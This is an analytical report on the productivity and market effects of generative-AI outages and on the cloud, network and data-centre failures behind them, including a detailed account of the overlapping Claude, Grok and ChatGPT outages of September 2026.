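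By contrast, the final paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), found no significant change in overall output. It compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Routine work was the exception. The chance that an Italian user closed an issue (a logged bug or request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, or about a third. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, but this effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that faulty answers from ChatGPT may have been slowing these users down.

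Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Code* by studying the same ban for longer. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, and matched the Italians with similar users in the other two countries. Output in Italy fell 6.4% during the ban. It fell 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and their output had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

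The difference in length explains only part of the disagreement, since Bonabi and colleagues found a 7.9% drop in the first week alone. The studies also measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did anything productive each day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted each contribution. A developer who went from ten contributions a day to three would still count as active in Kreitmeir and Raschky's study. But Kreitmeir and Raschky say their results were broadly similar when they used counts, so the disagreement over novices remains unresolved.

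Bonabi and colleagues estimated that the loss varied from week to week during the four-week ban, at 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%, though only the first and last figures were statistically distinguishable from zero. The weeks after the ban are a rough test of whether the work was delayed or lost. To make up a 6.4% loss over four weeks, developers would have had to work about 6.4% above normal for the next four. Their output over those weeks was 0.7% below its level before the ban, with a margin of error of about five points, so they evidently hadn't caught up. Output in the last of those weeks was 5.8% above normal, but that rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

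About 90% of the contributions in that study were commits (saved changes to code), and fewer commits don't necessarily mean less finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that successive generations of AI tools raised commits by 180% in total but software releases by only 30%. If the same pattern holds when developers lose AI, a drop in commits overstates the loss of finished software.

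The ban affected office work too. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same firms. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts, and the ban made forecasts less accurate. The effect was stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-written text. A forecast is of little use once the company has published its results, so much of this work was probably lost rather than delayed.

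Some Italians got around the ChatGPT ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot also remained available throughout. The measured losses are therefore probably smaller than they would be if every AI tool went down at once.

### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US stocks fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. They identified eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours, according to Chong in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. Chong puts the fall at roughly 10% of average trading volume, but Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, also from the university, puts it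 at roughly 6%.

The decline in trading became marked only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. The decline was larger for companies that released news just before or during the outage, which a general lull in the market would not explain. Investors can still place orders after the outage, but by then others may have acted on the news and moved the price.

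*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) uses 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 to study individual investors. It offers early evidence that generative AI leads these investors to herd, or trade in the same direction, and that this herding adds a new risk to the whole market.

These results may not hold today. Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions now use several AI tools, so an outage of one tool should not shut down the market.

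### Why a long outage is not a short one multiplied

A firm can't estimate the cost of a month without AI by multiplying the cost of an hour without it. People can fill an hour with other tasks, and the investors in Cheng and colleagues' study traded almost normally for the first half hour of an outage. Over a month, postponed work piles up, deadlines pass and customers leave. Support agents can get through an afternoon with the AI answers they remember, but those answers may go out of date as products change.

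Longer outages also give people time to adapt, which reduces the loss per day. People may not return to the model afterwards. In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% of the affected developers' pull requests named it. The longest interruption in these studies was in Italy, where one chatbot was unavailable for four weeks. None of the studies measured what happens when a firm that has reorganised its work around AI loses all access to it for months.

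### A worked example

Suppose a company receives 500 calls an hour and its AI system handles half of them. The system is down for 40 hours in a year, slightly less than 99.5% availability allows.

40 hours × 500 calls × 0.5 = 10,000 affected calls.

If a company misses 10,000 calls and answers 70% of them later, it delays 7,000 calls and loses 3,000. Only some of the figures needed for this calculation are easy to find.

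| Figure | What the firm usually knows |
|---|---|
| 40 hours of outage | The provider's published downtime, which may differ from the firm's own |
| 500 calls an hour | The average, but not always the number during the outages |
| Half handled by AI | The usual share, if the system logs each call |
| 70% answered later | Rarely known |

The loss depends heavily on the last figure. If the company eventually answers 90% of the affected calls, it loses 1,000, and if it answers 50%, it loses 5,000. To measure that share, it would have to recognise, for example, that a customer who emailed on Tuesday had failed to get through by phone on Monday. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in customer service at the online retailer Alibaba, advises managers to track repeat contacts alongside speed and customer ratings. Even that record won't show whether someone who never got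 back in touch solved the problem alone or went to a competitor.

Repeat calls can also inflate the total. If each customer tried twice during an outage, the 10,000 failed calls came from 5,000 people. The total can also be too low, because the provider outages described earlier clustered in working hours. If calls arrived at 800 an hour during those times, the same 40 hours would affect 16,000 calls and lose 4,800.

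Delayed calls cost money as well. If staff spend six minutes on each of the 7,000, they need 700 extra hours.

The loss would be smaller if the AI only helped staff answer calls. Suppose the company had just enough staff to handle all 500 calls an hour with an assistant that made them 15% faster, as in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study. If they fell back to their old pace without it, they would handle about 435 an hour. Over 40 hours they would miss about 2,600 calls rather than 10,000, and fewer if they remembered what they had learned from the assistant.

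## Cloud and network failures that took AI services with them

Some of the widest AI outages began at companies that had not built the models. In Wu's registry of incidents, trouble at a cloud company was the most common stated cause of developer disruptions. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate services fail because of something they share. Google Cloud, Amazon and the network company Cloudflare each had a large common-cause failure in 2025 and published a detailed account of it.

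### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's Service Control program checks whether the sender of a request to the company's cloud services has permission and is within its quota (the amount it may use). On 29 May 2025 Google added new quota checks to the program. Engineers released the code one region at a time, which should have limited the damage from any bug. But the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release.

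At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region, according to the copy of Google's incident report in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

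Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Within 40 minutes they had turned off the new checks everywhere, and the smaller regions began to recover. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery there took about two hours and 40 minutes. Google says the main incident lasted three hours, but Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, did not fully recover until 6:18 p.m., about seven and a half hours after the trouble started.

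Google took about an hour to post its first notice, because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

The failure then reached Cloudflare, which ran part of its Workers KV database on Google's cloud. Many Cloudflare products read their settings and login details from Workers KV. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report that about 90% of requests to it failed during an outage of two hours and 28 minutes. Every request to Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running models, also failed, as did 97% of requests to its AI Gateway at the worst point. A business that used this gateway to reach several AI providers could have lost access to all of them at once. Amazon's AI services stayed up that day, according to VentureBeat, but a customer who reached them through the gateway might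 not have got through.

OpenAI's customers had trouble logging in for about two hours, which the company blamed on "multiple external internet providers" in a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Log in issues* (2025). Anthropic reported higher error rates for its API, developer console and Claude chatbot. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists Anthropic among the affected companies that rely on Google's services. The coding platform Replit and Character.AI also had problems.

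### Amazon's us-east-1 region, 20 October 2025

Amazon's outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon products use. The machines behind DynamoDB change constantly, so one program regularly writes a new plan of where to send traffic. Three copies of a second program, called Enactors, then enter the newest plan into the DNS directory. In us-east-1, Amazon's most popular region, in Northern Virginia, two Enactors interfered with each other:

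1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the second Enactor entered a much newer plan.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and, without checking again, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor, clearing out old plans, deleted the one that was now in use, which removed every network address for DynamoDB in the region.

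This was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The deletion also prevented the Enactors from entering further plans, so engineers had to repair the directory by hand.

DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers had restored its network addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Amazon's system for starting new virtual servers keeps a temporary registration for each physical machine and depends on DynamoDB to renew it. Many registrations expired during the outage. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all, but renewals timed out before they could finish and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting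 new work and restarting the machines that managed the registrations, which cleared the queue. The system that connects new servers to the network then had to work through a backlog. Servers that were already running stayed healthy.

Some failures spread to other regions because they relied on login systems in us-east-1. Customers in those regions got errors when they tried to sign in to Amazon's management console with their account's main credentials. In every region, customers of the data-analysis service Redshift could not run queries with one common type of login. For nearly three hours, customers could not open support cases. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system holding account records returned invalid data, which caused the site to block legitimate users.

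The AI search company Perplexity went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed Amazon, NDTV reported. Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres, left some callers with busy tones or silence. OpenAI's customers had trouble logging in for about two hours. Its notice, copied in IsDown's *Single Sign On (SSO) login issues* (2025), gave no cause. But OpenAI reported recovery at 2:43 a.m. Pacific time, three minutes after customers could fully reach DynamoDB again, so a connection to the Amazon failure is likely.

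Claude's website also failed for a few minutes that morning, while Amazon was still recovering. Anthropic traced the problem to a faulty update of its own edge proxy, the software that receives visitors' traffic, according to IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025).

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for about 20% of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, its engineers changed the permissions on an internal database, which caused a routine query to return duplicate rows. Cloudflare used this query to build a file of "features", the traits its software uses to tell human visitors from bots. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software could handle at most 200. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit, and the software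 crashed.

Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were updating the database in stages, so at first some versions of the file were good and others bad, and the network repeatedly failed and recovered. This looked like an attack, and the suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's machines, went down by coincidence. The first errors reached customers at 11:28. Engineers installed a good file at 14:30, and all services were back at 17:06, five hours and 38 minutes after the errors began.

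On an older version of Cloudflare's software, websites stayed up but every visitor got a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away real people. Most customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare security check that had failed too.

The effect on AI services depended on how people reached them. ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's developer site failed for many users for about three hours, but the API and the phone apps kept working, according to OpenAI (2025). Anthropic's notices, copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025), listed only the Claude website as affected. An office whose staff used both chatbots in a browser could lose them at the same time, while a company that called the same models through an API might notice nothing. Anthropic announced a fix at 12:20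 and did not blame an outside supplier until 14:15. The network's temporary recoveries may have made the fault look solved.

### Drone strikes on Amazon's Middle East data centres, March 2026

On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). The strikes disabled two of the three availability zones (groups of data centres meant to fail independently) in Amazon's UAE region. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size.

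Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Later in March, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* reported further disruption in Bahrain. Rebuilding a damaged data center takes longer than reversing a bad software change, which engineers can do in hours, and customers whose only copy of their data is in the building have to wait.

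Claude had an outage the next day, and some reports, such as BingX's *AWS Middle East fire halts Claude and ChatGPT services* (2026), connected the two events, but no evidence has established a link. Anthropic posted its first notice at 11:49 UTC on 2 March, more than a day after the strikes. According to Cybersecurity News, its engineers first located the trouble in the website's login system, and found about two hours later that some API methods were failing too. GMT8 Press' *Claude from Anthropic and related application services were temporarily suspended* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had been dealing with "unprecedented demand" over the previous week. Vonng, a blogger, argued that a surge of users explained both the delay and the login failures better than the damaged buildings did. Work moved out of the Gulf could in principle have overloaded machines elsewhere and caused a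 delayed outage, but nobody has shown that this happened to Claude.

### Automatic copying, central systems and backlogs

As a usual precaution, Google released its new code region by region, and Cloudflare changed its database permissions in stages. But Google's quota policy and Cloudflare's bot-defence file went everywhere almost at once, because both companies treated them as data rather than as new software. They sent this data out quickly because quotas apply worldwide and a defence against bots has to keep up with new tactics. Google now plans to copy such data in steps, with time to check each one.

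Google also plans to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that requests go through if a check breaks. This is reasonable for a quota, since at worst some customers exceed their limits for a while, but it would be dangerous for a login system. Cloudflare designed its login product to refuse entry when it can't confirm who someone is, and all identity-based logins through it failed on 12 June.

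A service that runs in many places can still depend on a single location. Cloudflare designed Workers KV to run independently at each of its locations, yet every location needed the same central store for data it had not recently used. Amazon's regions are separate, but some of their logins went through Northern Virginia.

These central systems also help explain why fixing the cause did not end the outages. The times below are calculated from the companies' own timelines.

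| Outage | Cause removed after | Service restored after |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June | 40 minutes | 3 hours (Vertex AI: 7.5 hours) |
| Amazon, October | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November | 3 hours 2 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |

A backlog takes a long time to clear if the system has little spare capacity. Suppose that all the work that arrives during an outage waits in a queue. If the system normally runs at a fraction *u* of its capacity, then

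time to clear the queue = length of outage × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*).

If a service normally runs at 50% of capacity, the backlog from a two-hour outage takes another two hours to clear. At 80%, it takes eight hours. In Amazon's case, the queue could not shrink until engineers intervened, because jobs expired before the system finished them. Many chatbot users give up instead of waiting, which shortens the queue, but software that keeps retrying lengthens it. One remedy is to make each machine wait before retrying, with a random delay that increases with each attempt. Google's Service Control did not do this.

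### Running on more than one cloud

Keeping copies in several regions of one cloud would have helped with only one of the three failures of 2025. During Amazon's October outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them. Google's and Cloudflare's failures were worldwide. After the October outage, engineers debated whether to use several regions or leave the public cloud (InfoQ, 2025).

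Paying two cloud companies, like paying two AI providers, protects a firm only if the same service works on both. When Cloudflare launched Workers KV in 2018, it stored every item with two outside cloud companies and used whichever answered first. According to Robinson and Trautmann (2025), in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*, the two had different limits, interfaces and ways of failing, and their copies kept getting out of sync. In early 2025 Cloudflare moved to a single company while it developed its own storage, knowing that this was riskier but expecting it to be temporary. When that company had an outage in June, Cloudflare could not simply switch back, because it had dismantled the old set-up and the code no longer worked properly. It has since built a second store on its own machines, and early in that work it could already move everything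 over within minutes.

This is one company's experience, and Cloudflare handles far more data than most firms. But few firms can put as many engineers on the problem, and even Cloudflare decided that maintaining two clouds was worth the trouble only after an outage.

### How far AI models resemble clouds

Switching models avoids much of this work. A backup cloud needs an up-to-date copy of the customer's data, but a request to a model usually carries everything the model needs, so an application can send it to another provider by changing the address, the key and the model's name. Neural Inverse, which makes programming software, moved all its traffic to Claude on Amazon Bedrock during an outage of Anthropic's own API. The developers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 switched to an older model within a day. Switching is harder for products that keep files or run code on the provider's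 machines.

A bigger difficulty is that two models give different answers. Two copies of a file should be identical, so when Cloudflare's two stores disagree, its software keeps the newer version. No such rule can decide between two models. If two models each sort 95% of a company's emails into the right department but make mistakes on different emails, switching from one to the other would send 10% of emails to a different department, although the error rate would stay the same. Staff and software that had adapted to the first model's mistakes would have to deal with new ones. Neural Inverse avoided this problem by using the same model from a different seller, which helps when the provider's machines fail but not if the model itself becomes unavailable.

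Different models from one provider may also fail together. On 27 February 2026, a faulty settings change disrupted a safety filter that all of Google's Gemini models use. For nearly two hours, customers got errors from every Gemini model on Vertex AI, mainly in the United States and through Google's global address, according to Google Cloud (2026). A customer who switched to another Gemini model would have gone through the same filter.

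Both kinds of switch depend on spare capacity. On 20 October 2026, a power failure shut down one of Google's availability zones in London. Work that moved to the neighbouring zones overloaded them, causing errors for customers who had never used the failed zone, and the disruption lasted more than six hours. The AI market has even less room for displaced customers. Based on Menlo Ventures' estimates of API spending, and assuming traffic roughly follows spending, OpenAI and Google would have to handle about 2.4 times their normal load if they took over all of Anthropic's customers.

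## 3 September 2026: ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down together

On the morning of 3 September 2026, US time, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within 80 minutes of one another. Grok is the chatbot of SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Outages at any one of these services are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. A business that kept one of them as a backup for another could have lost both.

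### What the status pages recorded

Claude failed first. According to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a monitoring company's copy of the status entry, Anthropic posted a notice at 13:26 UTC. It had identified the cause by 13:41 and listed the affected models at 13:50: Mythos 5.1 and 5, Fable 5.1 and 5, and Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.6. By 15:25 only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 still had unusually high error rates. Anthropic deployed a fix at 16:06 and gave 16:16 as the end of the disruption, which had affected Claude's website, its API, Claude Code and the office assistant Claude Cowork. Anthropic called its list of models exhaustive, but according to WIRED, Claude Sonnet 5 seemed to have similar trouble briefly just after 16:00.

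Grok's problems began at 13:30. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) lists failures in Grok's website, its mobile apps, its version on the social network X, and its API in the eastern and western United States. ChatGPT and Codex began having problems at 14:43. OpenAI had a fix in place at 15:17, but its status page later recorded another period of errors.

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Length |
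|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | 3 hours 37 minutes |
| ChatGPT and Codex, as OpenAI told the press | 14:43 | 15:17 | 34 minutes |
| ChatGPT and Codex, in one copy of the status entry | 14:58 | 16:55 | 1 hour 57 minutes |

Accounts differ on the start times. Several put Claude's first errors at 13:23, three minutes before the notice in Pulsetic's copy. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok's failure at 13:30 the earliest confirmed, but also gives 13:23 for Claude. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts the start for all three companies at about 13:30, although OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour later.

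The records differ most for OpenAI. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) gives 14:43 for the opening notice and 15:17 for the fix. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) gives 14:58 for the opening notice, 15:50 for the fix and 16:55 for the close of the incident. OpenAI may have opened two entries under the same title, with Pulsetic copying the one for the later errors. IsDown also received complaints at about 14:27, 16 minutes before the notice it copied, so some users may have lost access to ChatGPT before the start time OpenAI gives.

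These differences affect estimates of how long the three services were down together. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated an overlap of 93 minutes, from OpenAI's 14:43 notice to the end of Claude's disruption. If ChatGPT recovered at 15:17, the overlap was 34 minutes.

Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers, also had problems that day. Its customers lose access to a model when that model's provider fails, as happened on 24 August. Cursor blamed "an upstream Anthropic issue" for the August errors with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and its own incident lasted more than three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 5* (2026).

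### What the companies said

SpaceXAI gave the most specific explanation. In a post on X, which *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reproduced, the company apologised for problems with Grok "following an outage at our Memphis compute center". It also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them. Musk promised action to prevent a repeat.

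OpenAI spokesperson Kathleen Chaykowski told WIRED that a "routing error" had made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable for some users. Complaints collected by IsDown are consistent with this, since people reported 404 ("not found") errors, which can appear when traffic goes to the wrong place. An overloaded service more often returns an error about capacity or too many requests.

Anthropic attributed Claude's outage to an infrastructure issue and declined to comment further to WIRED. It had told customers that it knew the cause 15 minutes after its first notice, but did not say what the cause was.

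None of the three companies appears to have published a postmortem by early December 2026. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear account of overlapping failures, companies can't judge how likely such failures are to happen again.

### Why the Azure theory failed

Early speculation focused on cloud and network companies, including Microsoft, whose Azure cloud serves many AI businesses. Microsoft, Amazon and Google reported no downtime on their clouds that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally. A missing notice is weak evidence at first, because Google took about an hour to post one during its June 2025 outage. But no notice had appeared by the next day, and an Azure fault large enough to stop three competing AI services would probably have stopped many unrelated businesses too.

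The companies' own explanations are also evidence against a shared cloud failure. SpaceXAI traced Grok's failure to its own computing centre, and OpenAI described a routing error without blaming a supplier. The staggered start times are weaker evidence, because a cloud failure can reach different customers at different times.

### Anthropic's lease in Memphis

A more plausible shared cause was Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with over 300 megawatts of power and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the centre's computing capacity. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, about $45 billion in all, and the agreement also covers capacity at the newer Colossus 2, according to Asianet Newsable.

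SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to a competitor because it had struggled to use it for Grok. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, recounts a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had wanted to train models across three sites, but the other two are more than ten miles away and the connection was too slow. 卜, in *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Colossus 1 mixes several generations of Nvidia chips, so the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones in a large training run. Both problems matter less when a data centre answers customers' requests, because a small group of chips can handle each request.

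The contract includes a 90-day cancellation right. Musk has said that SpaceX may need to take the capacity back if computing power becomes very scarce. Part of Claude's capacity therefore depends on a competitor's decisions as well as on its equipment.

The lease means that a fault in Memphis could disrupt Claude, and some of the evidence is consistent with one. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that Claude users saw error 529, "Overloaded". This could mean that Anthropic had lost machines and the rest could not handle the traffic, or that too many new requests had arrived. Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok, which would make sense if Anthropic moved work to the machines it uses at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

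Other facts make the connection less certain. SpaceXAI did not say which of its Memphis buildings failed. It had kept its newer sites for its own models, and Scientific American places Colossus 2, where the company trains Grok, in the Memphis neighbourhood of Whitehaven. If Anthropic occupies all of Colossus 1, an outage that stopped Grok probably affected a different building, or something both buildings need. The "compute partners" may not have included Anthropic, since Baxtel also lists Google, Cursor and the AI company Reflection as customers of the Memphis sites. Anthropic has not said how much of Claude's traffic runs there.

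A week after the outage, The Information published *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*, which 杨 summarises in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. According to the summary, construction work had accidentally disturbed a power line serving the Memphis data centre. The company's first two data centres had opened with a small fraction of the backup equipment that large cloud companies usually have, so the failure of a single device could stop a whole cluster. New managers are now adding spare power and cooling, and testing sites more thoroughly before they open.

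The article also reports that SpaceX said the failure affected its tenants Anthropic and Google. This is the most direct claim of a link, but SpaceXAI's public apology doesn't mention any tenants, so the names may have come from elsewhere. Including Google is also odd because its payments to SpaceX were due to begin only in October, although it may have started using the machines earlier.

A shared fault in Memphis is still the most likely reason that Claude and Grok failed together, but neither company has confirmed it. No public evidence connects ChatGPT to Memphis.

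### How much could be coincidence

AI services fail so often that some of their outages will overlap by chance. Pulsetic recorded another Claude disruption on 24 August, from 04:50 to 07:36 UTC, that affected Opus 5 and Fable 5. A Claude outage of nearly three hours on 3 September therefore needs no unusual explanation.

Wu's registry gives a rough idea of how often Anthropic and OpenAI should overlap. Two disruptions overlap if either begins while the other is under way. If Anthropic's 303 developer disruptions (2.8 hours on average) and OpenAI's 175 (5.1 hours) occurred at random over about 16,000 hours,

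expected overlaps = 303 × 175 × (2.8 + 5.1) ÷ 16,000 ≈ 26.

That is more than one a month without any shared cause. Most would pass unnoticed, because Wu includes disruptions that affected only one model or a small share of requests.

Counting only severe failures gives a much lower estimate of overlap. The availability figures that the companies displayed the day after the outage showed Claude's website down 0.6% of the time and ChatGPT down 0.36%. Random failures at those rates would overlap for 0.006 × 0.0036 × 8,760 hours, or about 11 minutes a year, compared with about 25 hours a year estimated from Wu's registry. Whether simultaneous failures of Claude and ChatGPT are routine or rare therefore depends on how severe a failure has to be to count. By most accounts, the outages of 3 September were severe.

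The near-simultaneous start of the Claude and Grok failures is harder to explain by chance. If Grok fails as often as OpenAI's services do in Wu's registry, about once every four days, the chance that one of its failures begins within seven minutes of a given Claude failure is 14 minutes out of 5,760, or about 0.24%. Across the 303 Claude disruptions in 22 months, that would produce fewer than one match on average. This match could still be luck, but the lease is a specific possible cause.

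### Users and software moving to whatever still works

Some users on X suggested that the outages had spread because people who lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT. Software can switch much faster than people, since a gateway that gets errors from one provider can send every request to another within seconds. Many programs also repeat failed requests. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, warns that automatic failover and uncontrolled retries can overload the remaining service just as everyone begins to rely on it. AI agents may add to the load, because a failed request can interrupt a job after several minutes and many steps, and the agent may repeat some of those steps.

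Traffic that moves during an outage strains a smaller provider more. Suppose again that API traffic is split in the same proportions as API spending, which Menlo Ventures estimates at 55% for Anthropic, 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google. If a fifth of Anthropic's traffic moved to OpenAI, OpenAI's load would rise by 0.2 × 55 ÷ 31, or about 35%. That would overload OpenAI if it was using more than 74% of its capacity before the shift. If a tenth of the traffic from both Anthropic and OpenAI moved to Google, Google's traffic would nearly double.

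This kind of overload had probably happened before. When ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity went down on the same day in June 2024, Perplexity told visitors it was over capacity because of a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*. ChatGPT had failed first, so its users may have moved to Perplexity. Nobody established whether those users also caused Claude's failure.

On 3 September, Claude began to fail before Grok did, so people leaving Grok can't have started Claude's failure, though they could have slowed its recovery.

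It is less clear whether people switching from Claude caused ChatGPT's outage. ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, as the working day was beginning on the American West Coast, so the number of people looking for a substitute could have been growing. But OpenAI blamed routing, and its statement mentioned only ChatGPT and Codex, whereas software that switched away from the Claude API would mostly have gone to OpenAI's API. IsDown's copy of the notice does list "APIs" among the affected parts. A surge and a routing fault could both be true explanations if engineers made a mistake while redirecting traffic to handle the surge, but OpenAI has not said that this happened.

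Gemini's problems fit the overload theory better. According to Tauschek, Ars Technica reported a sharp rise in complaints about Google's model, and in failures recorded by outside monitors of its API, between about 14:45 and 15:15 UTC. This matches OpenAI's 34-minute fault almost exactly. By then Claude and Grok had been failing for more than an hour, so people who lost ChatGPT as well had few alternatives. However, a network fault that affected both OpenAI and Google could produce the same pattern, and Google's status page listed no incident.

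### The arithmetic of a shared cause

A common-cause failure can remove much of the benefit of having two providers. Suppose that each of them is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Over a year that comes to about 53 minutes. Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from something they share, such as a data centre. When it fails, both go down together, for 0.1% of the year. The other 0.9% of downtime at each provider remains independent and overlaps only by chance:

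0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) = 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%.

Both providers are now down together for about nine and a half hours a year, almost eleven times as long as before, although neither has become less reliable. If the first provider fails, the chance that the backup is down too is about 11% instead of 1%.

| Share of each provider's downtime with a shared cause | Both down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
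| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 |
| All | 1% | 88 |

Adding a third provider helps little if it shares the weakness of the first two. Three independent providers, each down 1% of the time, would all be down together for about half a minute a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that stops all three, they would be down together for about 8.8 hours a year, only 42 minutes less than with two. Keeping two providers but halving the downtime that comes from a shared cause would cut their joint downtime from nine and a half hours to 5.2. Two models from different companies therefore protect a customer less than they appear to if both run in the same building.

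Outages at different providers can also coincide more often than multiplying their downtime rates suggests, even without shared equipment, because outages cluster at busy times. Suppose all of each provider's downtime fell within the same 40 working hours of the week. During those hours, each would be down 4.2% of the time and both would be down 0.18% of the time. Their outages would overlap for about 3.7 hours a year, four times the 53 minutes expected if failures were spread evenly through the week.

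The figure of a tenth is only illustrative. Cloud companies caused 27% of the disruptions with a stated cause in Wu's registry, but only some of these would have involved a company that two providers shared. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between providers' outages up to August 2024. Anthropic has since rented a data centre from the maker of Grok, so an estimate based on those years could now be too low.

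### 13 November 2026: Claude and Microsoft

Ten weeks later Claude failed during an outage at Microsoft, and again people suspected a link. The outage affected Microsoft 365, which includes email, calendar and office software. Claude has a connector that lets it read a customer's Microsoft mail, files, chats and calendar. Requests through the connector had been failing since 17:52 UTC on 12 November, according to outages.live's *Anthropic* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's notices. McNeal (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors*, confirms that the Microsoft outage caused this part of the disruption.

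The wider failure began 16 hours later. At 09:58 UTC on 13 November, Anthropic opened a new entry for a login fault on Claude's website and Claude Code (outages.live). Anthropic fixed that fault, but some services still performed poorly, and the connector remained a separate problem (Kapoor, 2026, *Claude AI outage resolved*). By 15:25 UTC the website, the API, Claude Code and several connectors were having trouble. Anthropic reported some recovery but warned that the errors might return.

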